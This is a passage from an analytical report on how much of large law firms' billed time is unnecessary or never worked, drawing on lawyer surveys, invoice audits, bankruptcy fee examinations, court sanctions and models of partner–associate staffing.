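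Corporate counsel and outside lawyers disagreed much more about efficiency. Over 80% of the corporate counsel thought hourly billing influenced how long outside lawyers spent on a case, and 74% thought it significantly reduced the incentive to work efficiently, according to a 1999 book excerpt on UpCounsel. More than 40% expected another billing method to lower bills moderately, compared with only 9.3% of outside lawyers. Corporate counsel were also more likely to call it unethical to bill two clients for the same travel time or to charge a second client for recycled work, although many had started their careers in law firms.

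Ross concluded that hourly billing may encourage inefficiency even more than fraud, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How Ethical Are Lawyers About Hours They Bill?*. Daniel Hapke, general counsel of a division of the defence contractor General Dynamics, told the newspaper that he saw little bill padding but did see "task padding". Clients thus suspected unnecessary hours more than unworked ones. Clients want lower bills and firms do not, so their agreement about fraud carries more weight than either group's view of efficiency. But clients may have underrated fraud, because an unworked hour is easier to hide from them than a silent second lawyer at a deposition.

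Judges were even more suspicious, at least about class actions in which the court sets the lawyers' fee. In an older survey by the law professor Arthur Miller, cited by the Federal Judicial Center, 63% of the judges who replied thought lawyers "often" worked more hours than necessary in these cases, and another 29% thought they sometimes did. Class members rarely watch the bill as a company would, so the problem is probably worse in these cases than in ordinary corporate litigation.

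### Accounts from inside firms

Lerman, a law professor, interviewed lawyers and paralegals, most of whom had worked at large US firms. One former associate was preparing a client's bill when he found ten or twenty hours for a managing partner who had not worked on the case. The partner spent his time running the firm, and colleagues called the hours he added to clients' bills the "Whitman Tax" (Lerman changed the names). Another partner read magazines for much of the month and then made up his time sheet from his associates' hours. A paralegal at a New York firm was told to record eight hours whenever he came in on a weekend, even if there was nothing to do.

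Nearly all of these are hours billed but never worked, whereas Ross's respondents mostly admitted to billing for unnecessary work. People who want to describe misconduct probably choose clear and striking cases, such as a partner inventing a day's work rather than an associate researching a point for too long. The interviews show that lawyers at prominent firms billed clients for invented hours and that junior staff knew. Lerman warned that her sample was extremely small and not random, so it gives little indication of how common the practice was.

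*The billable hours derby*, by Susan Fortney, another law professor, examines the pressure to bill. It reports on a 2005 study for which the NALP Foundation sent questionnaires to 1,138 managing lawyers and 4,649 supervised lawyers in firms, companies and government. About 12% (679) replied. In firms, 83% of supervised lawyers thought bonuses depended largely on billable hours, compared with 67.2% of managers. Of the supervised lawyers, 52% agreed that their career advancement depended mainly on hours, and 22% disagreed. Lawyers at the smallest firms billed an average of 19 hours more than their annual requirement, and those at the largest billed 129 more. The questionnaire recorded only total hours, so the extra hours could reflect hard work, unnecessary work or false billing.

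Parker and Ruschena had better data on firms because they could compare lawyers within the same firm. In 2010 the regulator of lawyers in Queensland, Australia, invited all 172 firms with at least seven lawyers to take an anonymous online survey, and 40 agreed. After dropping non-lawyers and firms with too few replies, Parker and Ruschena had responses from 324 lawyers in 25 firms. About a third of these lawyers worked in firms with 50 or more lawyers. Most had a billing target, typically around six hours a day, or 1,380 a year, far below the usual target at a large US firm.

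Of these lawyers, 34% had at some time been concerned about a colleague's billing, and 23% had seen someone at their firm pad a bill with work not done. 2% said this happened regularly, 16% said occasionally, and 6% had seen it once. The survey did not ask whether they had padded bills themselves. Asked how they would bill a flight taken for one client but spent working for another, 4% of partners and 14% of the other lawyers said they would charge both clients in full. The firms had volunteered for an ethics survey run by their own regulator, so Parker and Ruschena treat the results as a best case.

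According to the lawyers' written comments, some of this padding never reached clients. One respondent had seen it only in junior lawyers' draft bills, and had then explained to them what they could charge for. Others defended the practice. One argued that a lawyer who reuses a template that took years to develop undervalues the work by charging only for the minutes spent filling it in. Padding a bill for that reason raises the price without telling the client, by adding hours that nobody worked.

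### Polls and reports since 2024

In March 2024 RollOnFriday, a British legal news site, asked readers whether they inflated their time sheets. Nearly 900 answered, according to Irish Legal News' *London* (2024), and 35.5% of them admitted doing so (13% regularly, 12.6% occasionally and about 10% rarely). This is more serious than what lawyers admitted in Ross's survey, because it concerns time that nobody worked.

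But the sample is worse, because anyone reading the site could vote. The poll appeared at the end of an article calling padding "endemic", prompted by a tribunal's decision to strike off a newly qualified solicitor for misleading time records. Readers with experience of padding were more likely to be there. Since voting was anonymous, some may have answered as a joke, in keeping with much of the article. Others may have kept quiet about padding because it could end their careers.

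Reports from 2025 add anecdotes but no better numbers. After an English tribunal banned an associate at the firm Irwin Mitchell for inflating hours, including nearly 23 in one day, associates at several large firms described padding as common (*Lawyers Debate Billing Practices After Associate's Ban*). One said someone had logged hours in their name while they were on holiday. *Inflated Hours Case Exposes Cracks In Firms' Billing Practices* (Taddia, 2025) also reports that lawyers blamed "unsustainable" targets. The pressure has probably not eased. In a survey by the publisher ALM, 65.5% of lawyers and staff thought billable-hour pressure harmed their mental well-being, up nearly four points from 2024 (*More lawyers report billable-hour pressures affect their mental health, survey finds*, ABA Journal, 2025).

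### From the share of lawyers to the share of hours

None of these surveys measured hours. A lawyer who answered "sometimes" could have padded one afternoon in a career or an hour every day. Estimating the share of unnecessary hours from the share of lawyers requires knowing how much unnecessary work each of them did.

Suppose every lawyer bills 1,900 hours a year, close to the average US target, and 54.6% of them sometimes do unnecessary work to raise their hours. The table gives three hypothetical cases that fit the 54.6% figure.

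| Unnecessary hours a year, lawyers who admit it | Unnecessary hours a year, other lawyers | Share of all billed hours that are unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0 | 1% |
| 522 | 0 | 15% |
| 380 | 171 | 15% |

In the first case, each lawyer who admits the practice wastes about three quarters of an hour a week. In the second, the average is nearly eleven hours a week, which is more than most people would mean by "sometimes", although a few heavy offenders could pull it up. The third case requires less misconduct, because lawyers who never stretch a task on purpose still duplicate each other's research or sit through meetings where nobody needs them. A question about motives does not measure that waste. The survey therefore can't show whether the figure is 1%, 15%, or something outside that range.

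The RollOnFriday poll at least separates regular padders from the rest. If regular padders add 10% to their time, occasional ones 2% and rare ones 0.5%, and all lawyers work similar hours, the total inflation is 1.6%, of which regular padders account for 1.3 percentage points. If regular padders add 30% instead, the total is 4.2%. The total depends mostly on how much time the 13% who pad regularly add, which the poll did not measure.

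Reports of other people's padding are even harder to convert into hours, because many people may be reporting the same padder. If each of the 25 Queensland firms had one padder, and three colleagues noticed, that could account for the 23% who had seen it. Two thirds of Ross's respondents knew of padding, but a hundred associates may know of the same notorious partner. Law Department Management Blog's *High rate of bill padding, according to 1996 survey?* points out that the question set no limit of time or amount, so a single wrongful hour twenty years earlier counts as much as years of deliberate inflation. Three quarters of clients in that survey said they knew of padding, a higher share than among the lawyers, and the post suggests that some of them were giving an opinion about a high bill.

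The surveys also leave out hours that lawyers work but don't record. One RollOnFriday reader recalled a trainer at a large London firm who thought that under-recording, especially by juniors embarrassed at how long they had taken, more than made up for padding. Partners in the Thomson Reuters Institute survey most often left out their own time when they were learning an unfamiliar area of law. BenefitsPRO's *Professionals often understate hours they work* (2017) describes a similar habit among salaried staff in other fields who bill by the hour, some of whom enter eight hours after working ten.

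### Firm pressure or the billing method

The surveys cannot show that hourly billing leads to inefficiency and dishonesty, because most of the lawyers who answered them billed by the hour and there was no real comparison group. Woolley nonetheless wrote that American evidence has "demonstrated" both effects. Kritzer, who had earlier compared hourly and contingent-fee lawyers, reached a different view in a 2002 review of the research. As Parker and Ruschena summarise it, he thought that no particular fee arrangement makes lawyers more likely to behave unethically, though it may affect the form that misconduct takes. He thought the likelihood of misconduct depends instead on how marginal the lawyer's practice is, what pressure clients apply, which courts the lawyer works in and what the firm is like.

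Parker and Ruschena largely agree. They argue that lawyers pad their bills when they believe, rightly or wrongly, that colleagues do it and that nobody gets ahead otherwise. Their strongest evidence is the variation between firms. In eleven of the 25, more than half the lawyers had worried about colleagues' billing, and in two firms nobody had. Partners and junior lawyers also had quite different ideas of what their firm rewarded, with 61% of partners but only 33% of other lawyers thinking that a lawyer's ethical reputation always or mostly counted in judging performance. Fortney had found a similar gap over bonuses but could not rule out that her managers and associates came from different firms, whereas the Queensland partners and junior lawyers came from the same ones.

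Parker and Ruschena's findings on hour targets are less persuasive. Lawyers with a daily target were much more likely than those without one to feel pressure to bill (74% against 35%) and to have seen padding (24% against 9%), but only 43 lawyers had no target. When they compared whole firms, the differences were not statistically significant, and they found no evidence that using billable hours directly raises ethical concerns. But only four of the firms had no target, so the comparison could have missed even a substantial effect. Parker and Ruschena acknowledge that they could not test Kritzer's claim about fee arrangements at all, because 91% of the lawyers worked in firms that always or mostly billed by the hour.

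They also found that 19% of lawyers who said their firm had a procedure for detecting improper billing had seen padding, compared with 45% of those who said it had none. That might mean the procedures work. But in 14 of the 25 firms, lawyers disagreed about whether their firm had one, and someone who has seen a colleague get away with padding will naturally doubt that anyone is checking.

The temptation to inflate hours doesn't come only from inside firms. Richard Moorhead, a law professor at University College London, led a study that gave 441 law students in England and Wales a hypothetical case in which they could bill hours against company policy and earn a £3,000 bonus. King reports in *A quarter of law students would be willing to falsify time sheets* that about a quarter were willing to misstate their time. Their answers are weak evidence of what they would do at work, but few of them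 can have picked up this attitude from a firm's partners.

Kritzer may well be right about dishonesty, but the billing method could still have a large effect on hours, as South Carolina's switch to flat fees suggests. A client worried about integrity may see little difference between a lawyer who overworks a case for an hourly fee and one who neglects it for a fixed fee. But an estimate of how much labour a case takes would be too high if based on the first lawyer's hours and too low if based on the second's.

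Pressure inside the firm can distort time records even when the client does not pay by the hour. Several RollOnFriday readers pointed out that top London firms now do much of their work for fixed or capped fees, yet still set targets for recorded time. One said that on easy fixed-fee work the recorded time nearly always matches the fee, and another said the accounting software would not issue the agreed bill until someone added the missing hours. The comments are anonymous, but the incentive they describe is real. An invented hour on a fixed-fee case costs the client nothing, but anyone who uses the firm's time records to measure legal work will count it as labour.

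## What auditors and courts find in the bills

Surveys rely on lawyers to describe their own conduct, while auditors, fee examiners and judges work from the invoices and put a dollar figure on what they object to. Their cuts range from about 1% of a bill to more than 90%. The size of a cut depends only partly on how the lawyers worked. It also depends on who reads the bill, how long they spend on it and what the rules allow them to strike.

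### Audits of corporate invoices

For their 2016 Real Rate Report, the research company CEB and ELM Solutions, a Wolters Kluwer business that helps legal departments manage their budgets, analysed invoices from about 100 companies. The data covered $19.6 billion in fees and more than 5,900 US law firms, according to California Attorney's Fees' *Billing Record Substantiation*. ABA Journal's *Red-flag billing practices chronicled* reports that 21% of lawyers "upbilled" in 2015, rounding their time up to the next half hour or hour. About 40% submitted block bills, which lump several tasks into one entry, and 51% of timekeepers billed six-minute entries for things like a quick phone call.

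Of these practices, only rounding up always adds unworked hours. A block entry of 6.5 hours for "research, drafting and calls" may be accurate in total, though it doesn't show whether the research took one hour or five. A six-minute entry may be an exact record of a six-minute call.

The report estimated that upbilling could add about $29,000 a year to the bills of a partner who charges for 2,000 hours. At $616 an hour, the average partner rate that Thomson Reuters recorded in 2019, that is 47 hours, or 2.4% of the partner's billed time. If the 21% of lawyers who round up all add that share and the rest add nothing, upbilling makes up about 0.5% of all billed hours. Rates were lower in 2015, so the share would be slightly higher, but still small.

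Auditors see the time a lawyer recorded but not the time worked, so their evidence of rounding is presumably that too many entries fall on whole and half hours. Lawyers who reconstruct their day from memory also record round numbers, and some of their guesses will be too low. A lawyer who deliberately records 2.3 hours for 1.7 hours of work leaves no such pattern. Audits are therefore better at finding careless timekeeping than fraud, and they are little help in judging whether the client needed the work.

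Many companies are poorly placed to look further. Wolters Kluwer and Gartner surveyed 51 large and midsized companies and found that 62% had billing and staffing guidelines for their law firms, but only 6% thought the guidelines were suitable for auditing, according to Legal IT Insider's *Wolters Kluwer Survey Reveals Legal Departments Struggle with Billing and Staffing Guidelines*. Ryan Loro, president of LegalBillReview.com, said in *2025 Survey From LegalBillReview.com and In-House Connect Reveals Legal Departments Are Struggling* (2025) that many legal teams know about overbilling but lack the time and data to enforce their rules. Wolters Kluwer and LegalBillReview.com both sell invoice review, so they benefit if clients believe this.

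Software can now check every line of an invoice. Legal Decoder, founded by Joseph Tiano, has a program that tests each entry against 47 rules on staffing, workflow and record-keeping. One rule flags a bill when lawyers talking to each other takes up more than 40% of the time, compared with the company's benchmark of about 12%. Tiano's *AI-Powered Fee Examination in Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that about 20% of entries trigger a flag and that the flags lead to fee cuts of roughly 8% to 12%. Epiq's *Managed Invoice Review* advertises average savings of 6% on hourly bills. Wolters Kluwer promises savings of up to 10% compared with the review companies already do, a figure its *Numbers Don't Lie* bases on sample invoices from 59 companies.

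Nearly all such figures come from companies selling the service, and "up to 10%" is the best result, not the usual one. The savings also include entries struck for reasons that do not show the hour was unworked or unnecessary, such as a wrong rate, a task the client does not pay for or a vague description. In Tiano's own example, 249 entries over nine months, worth more than $750,000, all had the same description of corresponding with "multiple parties" about strategy. The resulting 50% write-off was plainly a penalty for bad records, since the entries do not show how many of the hours were useful.

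Another weakness of benchmarks works in the firms' favour. They compare a bill with what other firms charge for similar work, so they miss waste that is common to all large firms. If every firm sends two lawyers to a deposition that needs one, the software will not flag the second.

### Hours that firms leave off the bill

A partner has usually cut an invoice before an auditor sees it. In the Thomson Reuters Institute survey, partners reported how many hours they cut as well as why. The average per partner is the main evidence that bills can understate the work lawyers do.

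| Time written off | Hours per partner per year |
|---|---|
| Partner's own time, recorded and then cut | 308 |
| Partner's own time, never recorded | 76 |
| Junior associates' time, cut by the partner | 368 |
| Senior associates' time, cut by the partner | 104 |
| Other partners' time, cut by the partner | 84 |

Junior associates also reported about 50 hours a year of their own work that they never entered. That is slightly more than the 47 hours the upbilling partner adds, and far more lawyers may omit hours than upbill. For a partner who records 1,800 hours a year, cutting 308 removes 17%. Adding the rows together could count some hours twice, because an hour that one partner wrote off may also be among the hours a colleague cut.

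Many of these hours would count as unnecessary if they were billed. The largest item for junior associates is the learning curve, at 85 hours, followed by tasks that took too long, at 53. A fully informed client would not want to pay for either. But partners also wrote off 52 hours of their own time "to keep fees reasonable" and 28 because the client would not pay for certain costs, and some of that work was probably needed. Write-offs therefore bring the invoice closer to what the client needed, but make it less accurate as a record of the hours people worked.

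The table's precision is misleading because the figures are respondents' estimates of their own habits, and estimates of unrecorded time cannot be checked against records. Lawyers may also remember undercharging clients more readily than rounding up their hours. Some written-off hours may never have been worked, as with the padded draft bills that one Queensland lawyer had corrected.

A firm's realization is the share of the value of its time, at the firm's rates, that it bills or collects. Realization fell steadily in the decade after the 2007–09 recession. Josten's *Law Firm Partner Profits* explains that the share firms collected closely tracked the share they billed, so most of the loss had already happened before clients saw the invoice. But realization measures money, and a discount lowers it without removing any hours. Partners in the survey gave an average up-front discount of 11.2%.

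### How bankruptcy courts review fees

Most corporate legal bills are private. The main exception is bills in Chapter 11 cases, in which a company reorganizes its debts under US bankruptcy law, usually while it keeps operating. Fees for the company's lawyers, and often for those of its creditors' committee, come out of the company's assets, called the estate. A judge must approve the fees, so firms file their time entries in court.

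The legal test is close to the definition of a needed hour. The Bankruptcy Code allows pay for "actual, necessary services". In a 2024 decision on the fees in a cryptocurrency lender's bankruptcy, *In re Celsius Network LLC*, Judge Martin Glenn of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York explained that courts judge necessity as of the time the lawyers did the work. They ask whether a reasonable lawyer would have thought the work likely to benefit the estate.

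Applying the test is harder. Nancy Rapoport, a law professor who has reviewed fees for bankruptcy courts, points out that the people who pay for the work are usually not the ones watching it. In ordinary litigation, a client gets a monthly bill and can dispute it, but in Chapter 11, a single firm's fee application can run to thousands of pages and often arrives long after the work. Rapoport adds in *Want to Take Control of Professional Fees* that few clients have been through such a case before, so they have to take their lawyers' word for what it needs.

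She thinks the firms whose bills she reviewed were trying to stay within the guidelines, and that lawyers in these cases do not set out to do unnecessary work. Fees mount because lawyers work very fast, have no data for planning who should do what, react to each other's moves and worry about missing something important. Her *Client-Focused Management of Expectations for Legal Fees in Large Chapter 11 Cases* (2020) describes professionals making decisions themselves without involving their clients deeply. If she is right, much of the excess is work that lawyers sincerely believed the client needed, so they would not report it in a survey about padding.

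### LoPucki and Doherty's overcharge

*Professional Overcharging in Large Bankruptcy Reorganization Cases* (LoPucki and Doherty, 2008) is the best-known attempt to measure excess fees across many bankruptcies. It uses statistics, rather than a review of time entries, to study 74 bankruptcies of large public companies that concluded between 1998 and 2003. With the year and the court's location controlled for, three variables explained nearly 87% of the variation in fees between cases: the company's assets, the number of days in bankruptcy and the number of professional firms involved. Fees and expenses rose by about 10.4% a year.

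An 87% fit doesn't show that fees follow the needs of the case, because the same variables would explain the variation equally well if every case took a third more hours than it needed. LoPucki and Doherty saw a different problem, which is that a longer case with more firms involves more work but also gives professionals more chances to bill.

LoPucki and Doherty used a second model to try to separate a case's complexity from the opportunity to bill. They replaced the original three variables with the number of employees, the length of the docket (the court's list of filings) and the number of classes of creditors in the reorganization plan, which they believed measure complexity but not the opportunity to bill. The second model explained about as much of the variation in fees as the first, but it predicted significantly lower fees for companies with assets above about $770 million. They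 call the difference an overcharge because the complexity of the case does not justify it.

This approach is ingenious, but it measures the overcharge in dollars rather than unnecessary hours, so charging large companies higher rates for the same hours would also produce an overcharge. The figure covers financial advisers and other professionals as well as lawyers. It also depends on the second set of variables capturing all the complexity that matters. Two companies with the same number of employees and creditor classes can have finances that differ greatly in complexity, and assets may reflect some of that difference. The docket, in contrast, can hide waste because lawyers lengthen it by filing motions. A case with many needless motions would look complex, and the model would treat some of the waste as justified.

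The growth in fees is also weak evidence about hours, because rates alone can rise that fast. ION Analytics found that the average hourly rate of bankrupt companies' lead law firms rose 8% in the year to early 2026, to $1,481. The growth in fees may not have lasted, either. In *Are Ch. 11 Professional Fees on the Upswing?*, Kokini and Yozzo of FTI Consulting, which earns such fees, used case data to test the claim that fees have run up since the COVID-19 pandemic and answered "not really".

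For a 2011 book, LoPucki and Doherty expanded the study to 102 cases, including Enron and WorldCom, and put the fee applications and court orders online. Their *Professional Fees Data* lists the files, which researchers could use to study hours directly, task by task.

### What fee examiners cut

In very large cases the judge may appoint a fee examiner to read the applications. In the bankruptcy of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022, lawyers and other professionals had billed nearly 35,000 hours by the end of January 2023. The examiner, Katherine Stadler, equated this to four solid person-years, according to CoinDesk's *FTX's Bankruptcy Fees Already Topped $200M, Court Examiner Says* (2023). Her comparison counts 24 hours a day. At 1,900 hours a year, it is over 18 years of work, billed for less than three months. By February 2025 the total cost had reached about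 $950 million, of which the lead law firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, had received more than $248.6 million, according to BNN Bloomberg's *FTX's US$950 million bankruptcy fees among costliest since Lehman* (2025).

The FTX fee examiner's *Fee Examiner's Summary Report on Fee Review Process* (2023) covers work from May to July 2023. Eight firms, including financial advisers, asked for $109.7 million in fees, and Stadler, the examiner, recommended cutting $1.7 million, or 1.6%. She set aside a much larger amount as "reserved issues", to negotiate or argue about later. The table shows the recommended cuts and the reserved amounts for the five law firms. The last column adds up the sums she listed for these three months.

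| Law firm | Client | Fees requested | Agreed cut | Fees still in question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sullivan & Cromwell | FTX | $32.3m | $585,000 (1.8%) | about $8.5m (26%) |
| Quinn Emanuel | FTX | $10.0m | $125,000 (1.3%) | $0.4m (4%) |
| Landis Rath & Cobb | FTX | $1.1m | $36,000 (3.2%) | none |
| Paul Hastings | Creditors' committee | $9.1m | $61,000 (0.7%) | $6.8m (75%) |
| Young Conaway | Creditors' committee | $0.4m | $11,000 (2.9%) | $0.1m (34%) |

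The law firms gave up 1.5% of their fees, while Stadler still had questions about roughly 30%. She was not alleging that 30% of the work was unnecessary. Most of the Sullivan & Cromwell fees she questioned were for lawsuits to recover payments FTX had made, where the time entries were too vague to show which lawsuit they belonged to. Some of the Paul Hastings items may overlap. The 1.5% is not her estimate of the excess either, because she put off subjective questions such as staffing and time spent on particular projects. She did so partly because bankruptcy law treats interim payments as provisional and partly to avoid distracting the lawyers from finishing the case.

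Stadler's concerns match the usual suspicions about large firms. She questioned meetings attended by many people whose contribution was unclear, and Young Conaway's practice of putting two partners on every matter. Paul Hastings billed $102,912 for preparing its own fee application, more than it gave up in the review. She also listed fees that firms ran up while negotiating with her.

In Chapter 11, one estate often pays lawyers on opposing sides and one examiner reads both sets of bills, which gives the examiner an unusual chance to spot hours that offset each other. In the FTX case, Stadler objected to $1.7 million that Paul Hastings, which represented the creditors' committee, billed for developing an alternative to FTX's own reorganization plan, which she called unnecessary. She also named motions that firms pursued "for strategic rather than substantive reasons". The committee's lawyers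 might reply that a rival plan gave their clients bargaining power, which is the usual defence of offsetting work.

Other examiners have agreed to similarly small cuts. In the bankruptcy of Kidde-Fenwal, a company facing mass litigation over toxic firefighting foam, the company's five law firms asked for $9.61 million and settled for $9.49 million, a cut of just over 1%, according to NALFA's *Fee Dispute Hotline*. In the Celsius case, reviewers sent the firms confidential letters, and the firms explained the questionable entries or accepted a reduction. Glenn approved every recommendation. Reviewers had questioned vague entries and the number of people at hearings in the bills from Kirkland & Ellis, which asked for $76.3 million over the whole case. The examiner found no problems in Latham & Watkins's $12.4 million bill.

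These cuts are far below the 8% to 12% that Tiano calls typical for Legal Decoder. Reviewers who use his software may find more to cut, or he may be describing the kind of bill on which it finds the most. He also says an examiner can succeed either by meeting a target for dollars saved or by improving the firms' billing until fewer entries trigger flags. An examiner who did the second well could report a very small cut.

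### State Street and the double-counted lawyers

Individual scandals provide firmer evidence that particular hours were never worked. Three law firms won a $300 million settlement from State Street Bank for investors who had accused it of overcharging on foreign exchange. The court awarded the firms nearly $75 million, about a quarter of the settlement. The firms had submitted their hours because judges often check such a percentage against them.

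Two of the firms, Labaton Sucharow and Lieff Cabraser, had "lent" lawyers to the third, the much smaller Thornton Law Firm, according to Legal Newsline's *First Circuit asked to settle gripe between class action lawyers, judge*. The same hours then appeared in two firms' totals. Labaton told the court that it had double-counted the hours of 17 temporary staff attorneys, worth over $4 million, according to *Arkansas Teacher Retirement System v. State Street* from the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which includes the group that challenged the fee. Labaton admitted this after a Boston Globe reporter had spotted the problem. No class member had objected to the fee, and the judge had already approved it.

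In a 2017 order in *Arkansas Teacher Retirement System v. State Street Bank and Trust Company*, Judge Mark Wolf raised questions about the "accuracy and reliability" of what the lawyers had submitted (Wolf 2017). He appointed a retired judge to investigate, who recommended that the firms return up to $10.6 million, according to Mintz's *Special Master Recommends Return of $10.6 Million in Attorneys' Fees* (2018). In 2020 Wolf went further and reduced the fee award to $60 million, according to Justia's docket for *Arkansas Teacher Retirement System v. State Street Corporation et al*. He wrote that the case showed "that in class actions not all lawyers are trustworthy" (quoted in Mealey's 2020).

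The award fell by more than three times the value of the double-counted hours, so the reduction does not measure them. Wolf was also considering that Labaton had paid $4.1 million to a Texas lawyer who did no work on the case, and that Lieff Cabraser had misdescribed a study of typical fees. When Lieff Cabraser appealed its sanction, the appeals court said that lawyers seeking such fees owe the judge "an elevated level of candor". It reasoned that the bank had agreed to the settlement and "had no dog in the hunt for fees", as ABA Journal's *Lieff Cabraser loses appeal of sanction for 'materially misleading' description* reports. A corporate client has much more reason than the bank did to notice the same names on two firms' invoices.

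### Navient and overstaffing

The Navient decision of May 2021 concerns hours that were worked but unnecessary. Creditors had tried to force Navient Solutions, a student loan company, into bankruptcy. Navient's lawyers defeated the petition and asked the court to award $524,051 for their fees and costs. The judge allowed $40,798, a cut of 92%.

Cook (2021), in *Update on Business Bankruptcy Legal Fees and Professionalism*, gives the judge's reasons. Navient's motion was "overstaffed with too many lawyers and paralegals from two law firms". One firm used five partners, four associates and a paralegal, and the partners alone billed nearly 200 hours in a month. Nine lawyers, five of them partners, attended the hearing on the motion. The same firm also block billed 446 hours, 84% of the total request. The judge called the cut "a practical means of trimming fat from a fee application".

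The award does not show that 92% of the hours were unnecessary. At the block-billed hours' average rate of about $990, it pays for 41 hours, and two firms probably needed more than that to defeat an attempt to force a company into bankruptcy. The judge could not tell what work the block-billed hours covered, and the law put the burden of explaining them on the lawyers. Navient might also have been content with the staffing. A company facing forced bankruptcy may sensibly pay for more partners than it needs, but the opposing creditors do not have to reimburse the extra expense.

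Cook collects other cases in which judges objected to the work itself. In Taxman Clothing (1995), an appeals court ordered a lawyer to return about $78,000 of the $85,000 he had received, because he had pursued lawsuits that brought in only $44,000 and that any reasonable lawyer would have known were not worth the cost. In a 2021 case, another appeals court upheld a fee reduction for the "over-lawyering of an elementary Chapter 7 case" (Chapter 7 is the simpler procedure for liquidating a debtor's assets). Cook, himself a bankruptcy lawyer, thinks the common fault is poor judgment more than greed. In his view, a junior lawyer may attend a hearing to learn, but the client should not be charged for it.

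### Prosecutions

Criminal cases rest on much stronger proof but involve far fewer lawyers. Ross mentions only "a few sensational disbarments and criminal prosecutions" for overbilling. Lerman's *Blue-Chip Bilking* (1999) collects cases of billing and expense fraud at well-regarded firms. The best-known case from those years is that of Webster Hubbell, a partner at the Rose Law Firm in Arkansas who became a senior official in the US Justice Department. He pleaded guilty in 1994 to mail fraud and tax evasion over money he had taken from his firm and its clients, and went to prison.

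A prosecutor has to prove that the lawyer knew a bill was false. An invented hour or a personal expense charged to a client can meet that standard, but an associate's unnecessary fifth day of research almost never will. Prosecutions therefore can't show how many billed hours were unnecessary. They also can't show what share of billed hours were never worked, because the number of convictions depends on who complains and which cases prosecutors bring.

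### Why the cuts set no firm limits

The waste in large-firm bills could be lower than the examiners' 1% or 2%, or higher than the share cut in the harshest court decisions, because reviewers strike some needed hours and miss some waste. Judges, for example, strike needed hours whenever they cut a bill for vagueness.

Bill reviewers do not have time to check whether each task took longer than necessary. Tiano estimates that manual review takes 35 hours per $1 million of fees. At $1,481 an hour, $1 million buys about 675 hours of lawyers' time, so the reviewer has roughly three minutes for each hour billed. That is enough to notice that nine lawyers attended a hearing, but not that a memo took 20 hours when a well-organized team would have needed eight, because the reviewer would have to redo much of the research.

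Reviewers who cannot tell which hours were justified often cut the bill by a percentage. In June 2026 the US Trustee's office, which oversees bankruptcy cases for the Justice Department, asked a judge to take 20% off Weil Gotshal's fees in a Manhattan landlord's bankruptcy (Archer, 2026, *US Trustee Seeks Fee Cut For Weil In NYC Landlord Ch. 11*). Other cuts are largely about the lawyers' rates. A New York appeals court recently upheld a fee reduction from about $588,000 to $250,000 in a foreclosure case where the rates were above market (Santiago, 2026, *CMBS trustee wins foreclosure but court guts its attorneys' fee demand*).

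Firms can also adjust their bills before an examiner reviews them. Suppose two firms each spend 120 hours on work that needed 100. One removes 15 hours before filing and asks for 105, and the examiner cuts 2%. The other expects to lose 10%, so it adds 13 invented hours and asks for 133, and the examiner cuts it to 120. The recorded cuts are 2% and 10%, although both firms wasted the same 20 hours. Tiano markets his software to law firms as a way to correct bills before they file them, so removing hours in advance is probably common. Adding invented hours would be fraud, and a firm that did it would have reason to hide it.

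The bills that reach a court are also unusual because a bankrupt estate, a class of investors or a losing opponent generally pays them, rather than the client. That should mean more waste than in ordinary corporate litigation, but the lawyers may also be more careful because they know that a judge and perhaps a reporter will read their time entries. Nobody has compared the same firm's bills in both settings, so it is unclear which effect is larger.

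## Billing records by task and rank, and job forecasts built on them

Researchers with thousands of invoices can see which tasks take most of the time at large firms and who does them. They cannot tell whether a particular memo that took 20 hours should have taken eight, and someone reviewing a single bill rarely can. Forecasters have used billing records to estimate how much of lawyers' work could be taken over by computers. Both kinds of analysis depend on how firms staff their cases, because the same work can take two hours or eight depending on who does it.

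### When it pays to use a junior lawyer

A partner who can answer the hardest questions wastes that knowledge by spending time on easy ones. Garicano and Hubbard (2005), in *Managerial Leverage Is Limited By the Extent of the Market*, build a theory of law firms on this idea. Learning the difficult parts of a field takes a lawyer the same time and effort however often the knowledge gets used, so it is worthwhile only if enough difficult questions come in. Associates answer what they can and pass on the rest, which keeps the partner's time for problems that only a partner can solve.

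In their model, every lawyer has the same amount of time. One partner works with n associates, who can each solve a share q of the problems that clients bring. The n + 1 lawyers together take on n + 1 lawyers' worth of problems. The associates cannot solve a share 1 − q of these, and that remainder has to fit into the partner's time, so

(n + 1)(1 − q) = 1

In this model, each partner can support one associate if associates can solve half the problems, and three if they can solve three quarters. High leverage means that associates need little help. The model leaves out incentives, so its firms never add associates just to bill for their time, which makes it a standard for efficient staffing rather than a description of what firms do.

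Clients also care about rates. Suppose a partner who charges $1,500 an hour could write a memo in two hours. A junior associate who charges $600 an hour would take longer, and the partner would have to spend half an hour checking the memo.

| Who does the work | Hours billed | Cost to the client |
|---|---|---|
| Partner alone | 2 | $3,000 |
| Junior associate in 3 hours, partner checks | 3.5 | $2,550 |
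| Junior associate in 8 hours, partner checks | 8.5 | $5,550 |

If the associate needs three hours, the client saves 15% even though the invoice shows 75% more hours. If the associate needs eight, the work is overstaffed and the client pays nearly twice as much as it had to. The break-even point is 3.75 hours of the associate's time. A large number of junior hours is therefore not enough to show overstaffing, because we would also have to know how long the partner would have taken.

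The number of needed hours also depends on prices. If the partner charged $1,000 an hour, the two-hour memo would cost $2,000 and the delegated one $2,300, so a fully informed client would want the partner to write it, and the memo would need two hours of labour instead of 3.5.

A partner who gives the memo to the slow associate bills $5,550 for it and has an hour and a half free to bill to another client. So unless the associate had other paying work, the firm earns more from the delegation that costs the client most.

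### What delegation is worth

Garicano and Hubbard tested their theory on the 1992 Census of Services, which asked thousands of US law offices how many partners and associates they had. Among offices with any associates, the most common number was one. This fits poorly with theories in which partners exist mainly to supervise teams or run promotion contests, since one associate has nobody to compete with. Offices in larger cities had more associates per partner and more specialized lawyers, as their theory predicts, and the pattern was clearest among offices that served businesses.

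*The Returns to Knowledge Hierarchies* (2016) used data from 9,283 law offices to estimate how much delegation adds. Hiring a first associate added the equivalent of about 64% of a lawyer's productive time. Two lawyers who divide the work this way therefore get through as much as 1.64 lawyers working separately, and coordination takes up at most 18% of their time. The same formula gives about 9% for offices that did only corporate law and 29% for those that only represented plaintiffs in negligence cases.

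When a partner explains an assignment to an associate by phone, both bill for the call. A fully informed client would pay for both entries if the associate's lower rate saves more than the call costs, but an invoice reviewer may mistake the coordination for waste and strike one.

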